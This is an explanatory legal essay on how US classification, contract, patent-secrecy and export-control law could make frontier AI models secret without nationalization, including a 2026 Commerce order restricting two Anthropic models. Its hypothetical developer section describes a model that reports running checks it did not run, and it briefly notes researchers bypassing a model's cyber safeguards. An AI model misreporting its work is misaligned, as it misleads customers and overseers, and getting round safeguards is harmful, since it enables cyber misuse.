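# How Frontier AI Could Become Secret Under US Law Without Nationalization

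## What secrecy means in American law, and how it differs from nationalization

Private companies build and own the frontier models of the United States, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Secrecy here means a legal duty not to disclose information or a legal bar on other people seeing it. Nationalization is government ownership or operating control of a company or its models. The two are legally separate, so a frontier model could become secret while its owner stays private. Lockheed Martin, for example, has private shareholders and builds aircraft whose designs are secret, while the government owns a great deal of material that anyone may read. Discussions of AI often conflate secrecy with nationalization, partly because the best-known precedent combined them. In the Manhattan Project, the US government directed the work on the atomic bomb and also kept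 it secret.

### Classification and the ownership-or-control test

Classified information is information that an authorized official has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The current rules come from Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification. The rules may change, because a president can amend or replace an executive order without Congress, and the Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory body, spent part of 2025 evaluating structural reform.

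An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold together:

- The official has original classification authority. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates have it, and they may delegate it in writing.
- The US government owns the information, has it under its control, produced it or had someone else produce it on the government's behalf.
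- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods or weapons of mass destruction.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on how much damage to national security disclosure could be expected to cause: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Nuclear weapons information, legally termed Restricted Data, falls under the Atomic Energy Act instead.

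Subject matter would rarely prevent a frontier model from being classified. The order's eight categories include scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. An official who wanted to classify a model that breaks into power-grid software could cite either, and could easily describe the damage if a hostile government obtained it. The obstacle is ownership, because a company that trains a model with its own staff and its investors' money has not produced it for the government, and the government neither owns nor controls the result. The order builds this limit into its definition of "information", which excludes purely private knowledge. A Pentagon regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines classified information by the same test.

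NASA (1979), a rule last amended in 2013, covers the borderline case of a firm that sends the agency a proposal containing the firm's own proprietary ideas. If NASA accepts the proposal for support, the ordinary classification criteria apply. If NASA rejects it but thinks the content would deserve classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction", it explains to the firm why safeguarding would be appropriate, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive to release. It also tells the firm to protect the proposal as though it were classified until the agency with the strongest interest gives an advisory opinion. Officials may therefore read a private document, judge it dangerous and still regard it as outside the classification system, although NASA presses the firm to treat it as classified temporarily.

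A company with ties to an agency has a stricter duty. Under Obama's order, a contractor, licensee or grantee that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The soft spot in all this is the word "control". The order defines dozens of terms and leaves that one out. Its definition of government records does offer a clue, since it covers papers that a contractor holds "subject to the sponsoring agency's control under the terms of the contract", or of a license, certificate or grant. On that reading control arises from a legal relationship with an agency, and official interest in a subject is not enough. This seems the better reading, but it is not watertight. A government lawyer could argue that a license to release a model, or a copy of its weights on a government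 network, creates control of the relevant kind. (Weights are the numbers learned in training. With the model's architecture, they let anyone with enough computing power run it.)

Obama also barred officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". The rule does not protect applied work or basic research with a clear security use. It would probably cover a theorem about why neural networks generalize, but it would not cover a recipe for training a model to find software flaws. Much AI research falls between the two. Other provisions forbid officials from classifying information to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment or conceal violations of law. Officials also must not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so, but a company cannot enforce that rule in court because the order excludes it from judicial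 review.

### Three other ways to keep a model from view

Export rules restrict access by nationality. The government can leave a technology unclassified and still require a license before a company shows it to a foreign person, which broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident or protected refugee. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to such a person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American engineer can therefore read the material without a security clearance, but the company may need a license to show it to a colleague on a work visa.

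A company can also accept a duty of secrecy by contract, in return for money or access. The eCFR's *Security classification requirements and guidance* obliges agencies to include a security clause and a classification specification in any contract that requires access to classified information. Under the eCFR's separate rules for contractors, the agency supplies the guidance on what to treat as classified. Contracts can also restrict what a company releases about unclassified work. A US Army clause for research contracts, *Release of Information* (2010), let companies release what they learned or developed under some unclassified contracts. Under others, a company needed the contracting officer's approval before releasing information it had received under the contract or generated from it, with an exception for universities and laboratories working on campus. This duty covered the company's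 own results and applied because the company had agreed to it, without any official having to find that disclosure would harm national security.

Under commercial secrecy, by contrast, the company itself chooses what to withhold. Companies already keep secret the weights of most leading American models and most of the methods that produced them. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that developers were withholding key algorithmic secrets they would have published a couple of years earlier. A company can hold its employees to secrecy through confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law, but it can also end the secrecy at any time by publishing.

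Outsiders already cannot see the weights of a closed model, so a legal duty to keep them secret would change little for the public, though the developer would lose the power to release them. The public would lose more if secrecy covered things that developers now tend to publish, such as safety research and test results.

One model can fall under all four regimes at once, each imposed by a different party and lifted in a different way. For example, when a commercial model runs on a military network, its weights may be a trade secret, export rules may bar some of the developer's own engineers from the technology behind it, the contract may forbid the company to discuss the deployment, and the documents that officers feed into it may be classified.

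### Predictions of nationalization, full and soft

People use "nationalization" loosely in this debate. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "can obscure as much as it clarifies", and the best-known prediction is an example. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. Many readers took him to mean a takeover, but he wrote that it need not be "literal nationalization", and that the Pentagon's relationship with AI companies might resemble its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud providers, developers and the government. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.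 The companies may stay nominally private in this version, even though the research would be done under very strict secrecy.

The research group Convergence Analysis responded the same year with *Soft Nationalization*. It thought a full takeover unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, since the companies are so large and AI is so closely tied to the rest of their business. It expected the government to combine narrower measures as security worries grew, including clearances for key researchers, classification of some research and limits on customers. In the discussion below the essay, a member of the group wrote that ownership of frontier AI "is not the same as control". *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* is even more skeptical. It notes that electricity, steel, explosives and computing all matter to military power, yet most of them stayed private, with the government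 as a customer. It argues that large-scale nationalization is costly and unnecessary for keeping national secrets. The analogy is limited because nobody needed to keep electricity secret, whereas anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights has the model.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a more coercive option that still doesn't involve government ownership. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and control the distribution of materials and services. The paper suggests that the government might use these powers to monopolize computing resources, effectively banning frontier training outside its own project. It presents this as a possible reading of the statute, which nobody has yet tried to apply to AI in this way.

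In 2026 the debate over nationalizing AI moved from essays into politics, after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic over military use of the company's models. In Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was quoted as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". By June, as Mike Dolan reported in *Automatic for the people?*, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing that the government take 50 percent of the big AI companies. President Trump, whose administration had already bought 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, sounded interested in shares too. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed this trend. Spencer Ackerman, in *We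 Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), demanded nationalization, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, dependence on government purchasing and export controls as the beginnings of nationalization, and concludes that nationalization has already begun. This is a fair description of growing state influence, but it is too broad to be useful here, because if an export rule counts as nationalization, then secrecy without nationalization is impossible by definition.

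A passive government stake in an AI company would probably not meet the ownership-or-control test, because owning part of a company is different from owning the information it holds. A stake large enough to let officials run the company would make it much easier to claim control, and full ownership would meet the test. Officials could then classify the company's model weights like any other government secret, provided the remaining conditions were met. Nationalization would therefore remove the main legal obstacle to classifying a model, while a government that leaves the company private has to find another legal route.

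### Five questions and an imaginary developer

The routes differ so much that it helps to compare them by what triggers each one, whom it binds, what it covers, what penalty it carries and how it ends.

Information becomes classified when an authorized official decides to classify it under the four conditions. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard and that the separate facts do not reveal. The sanctions in Obama's order apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, not to the general public. They range from a reprimand to removal and loss of access, and criminal penalties come from separate statutes. The classifying official must set a date or event for declassification. The default is ten years, the usual maximum is 25, and a leak does not automatically declassify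 anything. People with authorized access may challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel, but the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO. More than half were there because an agency had missed its own deadline.

Now imagine a private American developer with no government contract, some foreign researchers on its staff and a successful commercial model. It has four items to protect or publish:

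- **The weights.** The company wants to keep these to itself.
- **A training method.** It makes models better at long tasks, and the researchers would like to publish a paper on it.
- **A dangerous-capability test result.** The company's own testers found that the model can break into a simulated corporate network without human help. They want to warn other developers and publish a summary.
- **A safety finding about the commercial model.** The model sometimes reports that it has run a check when it has not, and customers ought to know.

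On the first day, none of the four can be classified, because the company made all of them for itself. The training method may also be protected as basic research, if its link to national security is unclear enough. The test result has the least protection, because it describes a capability of obvious security interest and only its private origin keeps it from being classified.

If a government agency ran the same test, the result would be information "produced by" the government, and an official could classify it. This could happen under an executive order of June 2, 2026. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and has the National Security Agency decide which models pass the threshold. Participation is voluntary, with government access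 for up to 30 days before release, and CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* notes that the testing comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The same fact about a model could then be classified in an agency's files while the developer remained free to publish it from its own files, unless the company had agreed otherwise.

The safety finding has the least connection to the secrecy system, because it concerns an ordinary product and its paying customers. But if the company had found the fault during government-funded work under a contract clause like the Army's, it would have needed a contracting officer's permission to tell those customers.

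## Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid a private company to disclose an invention that the company developed with its own money. Officials can act only once someone has applied for a patent on the invention, which is how they learn of it. They can then issue a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids disclosure. Most private AI research cannot be classified because the government does not own or control it, but that limit does not apply to secrecy orders.

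The United States first issued patent secrecy orders during the First World War and revived them in the Second. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026), Congress made the power permanent in 1951 because the country was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, and the return of peace would automatically have released the patents the government was still withholding.

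### From application to order

A US patent application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person in the field to make and use it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application for national security risks, including the provisional applications that inventors file to secure an early filing date. Only 25 of its nearly 9,000 examiners do this screening, as a side duty, and they spend just over two minutes on each application. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* reports these figures from an October 2025 court motion by two federal employees' unions.

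The screeners work from a classified list of sensitive technologies. The 1971 edition, which the Federation of American Scientists obtained through a freedom-of-information request, included solar generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. When the government released the 2009 edition, it blacked out everything below the broad group headings. An AI company therefore cannot check whether its training methods are on the current list.

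The process for imposing a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, as it often does when it paid for the work. If it does, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* lets the head of an interested agency trigger an order if publication "might" be detrimental to national security. For a purely private invention, the Commissioner of Patents first decides that publication might be detrimental and opens the application to the defense agencies, which include the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. One of those agencies must then conclude that publication "would" be detrimental, a somewhat harder test. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgment.

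Once an agency has reached that conclusion, the commissioner must issue the order, and no judge approves it in advance. Inventors Digest quotes a patent official, Carone, who knew of no case in which the office had gone against an agency's recommendation.

A secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The law does not limit the number of renewals. An order in effect during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and one in effect during a national emergency declared by the president lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

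The applicant can petition the USPTO to lift the order and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce within 60 days. The USPTO forwards the petition to the defense agency that wanted the order, and that agency makes the first decision. More than 6,000 orders are in force, but the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates only about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit a disclosure. An applicant's best argument is probably that the information is already public, because the regulations expressly invite evidence that an order is futile. An applicant may also be able to end the order by deleting the sensitive passages, if the remaining text still explains how to make and use the invention.

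A company cannot avoid the screening by applying abroad first. Under the US Code, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to apply for a foreign patent on it until six months after filing at home. An inventor who applies abroad without a required license loses the right to a US patent, although the USPTO can forgive an honest mistake if the application contains nothing that would have justified a secrecy order. The USPTO expects 144 requests for forgiveness a year.

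### What each type of order permits

The USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, a chapter of the examiners' manual, explains that an order covers the invention in any form. Giving a conference talk about the invention would breach the order just as publishing a patent would. The government issues three types of order, which differ in how much the owner may still do with the invention.

| Type | When officials use it | Who may still see the invention | New orders, fiscal 2024 |
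|---|---|---|---|
| I | Critical technology with military or space uses, where the worry is unlawful export | People inside the United States with a legitimate business reason; patent offices in named allied countries | 145 |
| II | Classified or classifiable data, where the owner has a security agreement with the Pentagon | People whom the rules for classified information allow to see it | 94, plus 9 under foreign security agreements |
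| III | Cases that the other two types do not fit | Nobody new without the commissioner's written consent, though the order often comes with a permit that relaxes this | 102, plus 6 from agencies outside the Pentagon |

The hypothetical developer from the previous section has no security agreement, so it would receive a Type I or Type III order. Under a strict Type III order, the company could not explain its own training method to any employee who did not already know it on the date of the order. On its face, the law forbids disclosure but not private use, so the company could presumably keep training models with the method and selling access to them, though only with the staff who already knew it.

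The rules on disclosures made before the order would be awkward for a company with foreign researchers. If the company has described the invention to a US citizen in the United States, it must promptly tell that person about the order and the penalties. It must not mention the order to any foreign nationals it has told about the invention, and must send their names and addresses to the USPTO. A developer whose Canadian engineer had read a draft of the application would have to report him to the government without telling him about the order.

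### How many orders there are

The latest official figures are USPTO data reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which show 6,471 secrecy orders in force in fiscal 2024. Only secondary sources are available for fiscal 2025. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a patent attorney's video, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page whose figures run past its stated date, gives the same total, with 102 new orders and 30 rescinded. Adding those changes to the official 2024 total gives 6,543, but this does not officially confirm the 2025 figures.

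| Fiscal year | New | Rescinded | In force at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 (unofficial) | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 18 |

The USPTO issued an average of about 120 new secrecy orders a year over the ten years to 2024. In 2024 it issued 356, most of them at the request of the Navy and the Air Force. The unions' motion put the number at about 50 a year, out of 600,000 applications, which is too low as a general figure but roughly right for 2020, when the USPTO received 597,175 applications for ordinary patents and issued 45 orders. The unions may have used data from that period.

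The last column, which counts "John Doe" orders, matters most for AI companies. The USPTO uses that term for orders on inventions in which the government has no property interest, which would include a method that a developer invented with its own money. These orders are rare, and their number varies widely from year to year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, private inventors received 43 of the 85 new orders in fiscal 2018 and none in fiscal 2024.

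Outsiders cannot tell from the statistics whether any order covers AI, because the USPTO sorts orders by sponsoring agency and type and does not publish the technology. The Federation of American Scientists notes that most affected inventions seem to have military uses, but that the real scope is unknown while the criteria stay secret. In 2012, according to a notice listed in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy*, the USPTO asked for comments on withholding patents important to the country's *economic* security. That would have been a much wider ground for keeping commercial AI secret than national security, which is still the only ground in the statute.

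### Penalties and compensation

A person who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term applies to individual researchers and executives. The commissioner may also declare the invention abandoned, and the owner then loses the patent and all claims against the government based on the invention.

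In principle, an owner who obeys a secrecy order can ask for compensation. The right begins when the USPTO tells the applicant that it would grant the patent if not for the order. The applicant can then ask the agency that requested the order to pay for the damage it caused, for the government's use of the invention, or for both. If they cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. An owner who has not applied to the agency can sue in the Court of Federal Claims after the order ends and the patent issues.

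Few owners have won much compensation under the Act. To prove a loss, an inventor needs evidence such as interest from customers, licensees or investors, but the order prevents the inventor from approaching them. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes the case of Constant, who complained of lost financing and licenses and blocked demonstrations. In 1980 the Court of Claims accepted that such losses could support a claim, but after a trial he recovered nothing because his evidence of damages was speculative. In *Hornback* (1994) a federal appeals court ruled that owners could not sue for an unconstitutional taking of property and had to use the Act's own procedure.

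Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic did better, settling for $63,000 in 2015 after suing the Air Force over a secrecy order on their invention, a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The court refused to hear their free-speech claim because the government had already lifted the order. Nestor points out that inventors can hardly bring that claim while the order is in force, because they are forbidden to discuss the invention. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real", and the cases since then give little reason to disagree.

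A software company would face another obstacle to compensation because, unlike the secrecy order, compensation depends on whether the invention deserves a patent. US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and examiners often reject software claims on that ground. If an examiner finally rejected the company's application, the company would have to appeal to keep it alive, and under USPTO rules the appeal normally gets no hearing until the secrecy order ends. So the company could have to keep the invention secret for years without becoming eligible to ask for compensation.

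### The cryptography orders of 1978

The closest precedent for a secrecy order on AI research comes from cryptography, where civilians also began to do work that the intelligence agencies had regarded as their own. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and his partners applied for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler. Neither Davida nor Nicolai had government funding for his invention or access to secrets. In April 1978, both men received secrecy orders instigated by the National Security Agency (NSA).

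Davida's university protested, Nicolai went to the press, and the government withdrew both orders before the end of the year. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic error and described the Nicolai order as a well-meant attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed. The orders ended because of publicity and what was already in the open literature, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful. Inman said in 1979 that "there would have been no question of a secrecy order" if the inventor had chosen to publish in academic journals, a route that the secrecy-order law did not cover.

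### A training method under the Act

The imaginary developer's researchers want to publish their training method. If the company applies for a patent, it has to describe the method to the government, which can then impose a secrecy order. If the company keeps the method as a trade secret, or the researchers post the paper without filing, there is no application to screen and the Act does not apply. The 1980 House report complained that private inventors had to choose between publishing without protection and risking "Government confiscation of their ideas".

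The company could also publish first and apply for a patent afterwards. US law gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosure. Nestor argues that reforms in force since 2013 made this easier and so weakened the Act, because officials are unlikely to order secrecy for something already public. The company would risk losing patent protection in China and some European countries, which are much stricter about earlier disclosure. The Act also doesn't stop a company that files first from publishing before an order arrives, because the criminal penalty applies only to people who know of an order.

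The risk of a secrecy order hardly discourages the average applicant from patenting. Squires (2026), in testimony for the USPTO, reported about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, so 18 private orders would mean odds of roughly one in 26,000. That average is a poor guide for a company whose method plainly helps a model break into computer networks. But frontier developers have a stronger, commercial reason to avoid patents. A patent publishes the method, and a rival could then copy it inside its own data center, where the patent owner could hardly detect the infringement. The risk of a secrecy order therefore probably changes few of their decisions about whether to patent.

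Two studies suggest that heavier use of the Act would reduce follow-on invention. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Daniel Gross, 2019) examines the Second World War program, in which the government issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. It compares patenting in technical fields that received many orders with patenting in fields that received fewer. Inventors moved their patenting away from the fields with many orders. Secrecy also held back commercial use and later inventions that built on the secret ones, although it does seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (Gaétan de Rassenfosse et al., 2023) compares patents that had been under secrecy orders with similar patents that had not, using citations and similarities in wording to count the inventions that followed from each. The formerly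 secret patents had far fewer successors, and the gap did not close after the orders ended.

The wartime program was far larger than today's relative to the number of private inventors, and researchers can study only the inventions the government has since released. Still, both results suggest that if the government began issuing more than a few orders on AI training methods, developers could respond by filing fewer applications, and officials would then see less of the research that worried them.

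An order would also restrict only the people who knew of it. A second developer that found the same method independently could publish it, while the first company still could not. This is a serious weakness in AI, where several companies pursue similar ideas at once.

Secrecy orders mostly cannot cover the developer's other three items. A patent application has to explain how to carry out an invention, and a company can usually do that without including its model weights. A dangerous-capability test result and a safety finding are not inventions. However, under the USPTO's manual, an order also covers "any material information relevant to the application", including unpublished details. If the company had cited the network break-in test as proof that its training method worked, an order on the method could also stop it from publishing the test result.

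## Export controls and the release of AI models to foreign nationals

A developer that never applies for a patent avoids the Invention Secrecy Act but must still obey export controls, which apply to a company's own unclassified technology even if the company has no dealings with the government. The main civilian rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover commercial items and "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the EAR to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The order lasted 18 days. Its legal basis was doubtful, and no court ruled on it.

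### How the regulations work

The EAR govern "items", meaning physical goods, software and technology. Technology here means information, such as a blueprint, a manufacturing recipe or an engineer's advice, that people need to develop, produce or use something. Nearly everything of American origin is subject to the regulations, but most of it can go to most countries without a license.

BIS lists sensitive items and gives each an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). That number and the destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a license. Other rules, in Part 744 of the regulations, depend on the customer or the use, and can require a license even for an unlisted item if it is going to, for example, a foreign military-intelligence service. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a license for certain exports.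 The letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that BIS increasingly relies on such letters and sent some to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China.

Under section 734.13 of the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or learns it in conversation or in writing. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. Because whether a license is required depends on the country, a Canadian engineer may be free to read a document that a Chinese colleague cannot lawfully see without a license.

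Two exclusions protect open science. Section 734.7 excludes published information from the regulations. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, whether from a library, an open conference or a website. Researchers may also send a manuscript they intend to publish to editors or foreign co-authors. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend to publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. This exclusion covers only the results, so a team that uses controlled technology in its research still needs any license that technology requires.

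Companies can do fundamental research too, but a result becomes subject to the EAR once the company decides to keep it proprietary. Frontier AI developers withhold their best training methods for commercial reasons, which brings those methods under the export rules. The rules would not cover the same method if a university laboratory developed it and planned to publish it.

A willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. These penalties are much heavier than those for breaching a patent secrecy order.

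### The control on model weights

The Biden administration first put model weights on the control list in its last week in office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. BIS created a new entry for the weights, ECCN 4E091. The E stands for technology, so BIS classified weights as technology, not software.

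The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the strongest model with published weights. It also exempted closed models built on published weights, as long as the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. The control therefore applied only to weights that a company was already keeping secret, and the company could have escaped it by publishing them. BIS believed that no existing model had reached the 10^26 threshold.

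An exporter needed a license to send weights above the threshold to any destination. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 foreign countries and territories, including Canada, Japan and Taiwan, for which BIS would normally approve an application. BIS would normally refuse applications for anywhere else. Under the rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies based in the favored countries could receive weights without a license if they stored them in a secure facility. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, if a developer had trained them on chips subject to American controls. It waived the license requirement for deemed exports to certain permanent employees.

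Developers never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the compliance date of May 15, 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although people often call this announcement the rescission. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether the announcement was a rule. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance in the meantime. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. The blog Chemical Facility Security News could find no reason for the withdrawal (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

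A new rule about chips formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the new rule removed the worldwide licensing system, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that it rescinded all the regulations behind the old rule. This presumably removed the entry for model weights too, although neither account mentions it by number. If so, weights are now unlisted technology, and a company can generally share them with foreign staff unless Part 744 forbids the recipient or use, or BIS sends a letter.

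### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. The government considered this weakness grave, although Anthropic thought it was minor.

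On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HSF Kramer, it had 90 minutes to comply. The letter required a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This expressly included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

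The letter left American citizens free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The law firm also warned customers that a foreign employee could reach the models indirectly, through any office software that passed requests to them. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

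Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a license for specific exports of any item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick raised that fear about China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using the section against every foreign person. The government could answer that access to a hosted model is easy to pass on, so a customer in Toronto might be a front for an intelligence service in Beijing. That argument is reasonable for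 unknown customers but much weaker for a French researcher whom Anthropic has hired and can supervise.

The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 Act that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the same section to require, what evidence supported the order, and what would end it. Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not follow the procedure for licenses (S&P Global, 2026). That reasoning may be enough for the military-intelligence rule,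 but it does not explain how the department could also rely on the emerging-technology section without following that section's procedure.

Daily talks led to a partial exemption on June 26. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own. Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, the less protected version of the model, but the exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version built for the public. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, though no known order required it to limit the release.

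Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. His statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a BIS evaluation of the remaining risk that someone would divert the models. By then Anthropic had trained an additional safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models and quick reports of serious safeguard failures. The June 12 letter had applied "until further notice" and the department published no criteria for lifting the controls, so Anthropic had to negotiate their removal.

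### Weights, answers and remote access

The order depended on three claims: that an AI model is controlled technology, that the model releases this technology when it answers a foreign person, and that using the model over a network is an export. Most lawyers who wrote about the case found the first claim more plausible than the other two.

**Are weights technology?** Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and BIS took the same view when it created ECCN 4E091. The letter to Anthropic, however, named the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that technology must be information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter identified no such item.

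Opponents could also compare weights to object code, since both are long strings of numbers that machines run and people cannot read. If a court accepted the comparison, sending weights abroad would still be an export, but showing them to a foreign employee in California would not be a deemed export. BIS classified weights as technology in 2025, which counts against this argument but does not rule it out.

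Even if weights are technology, a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, because customers send questions to the company's servers and never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that these staff might include researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a model's answer to a prompt is not a release, because the user receives text without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access does not count because it reveals nothing.

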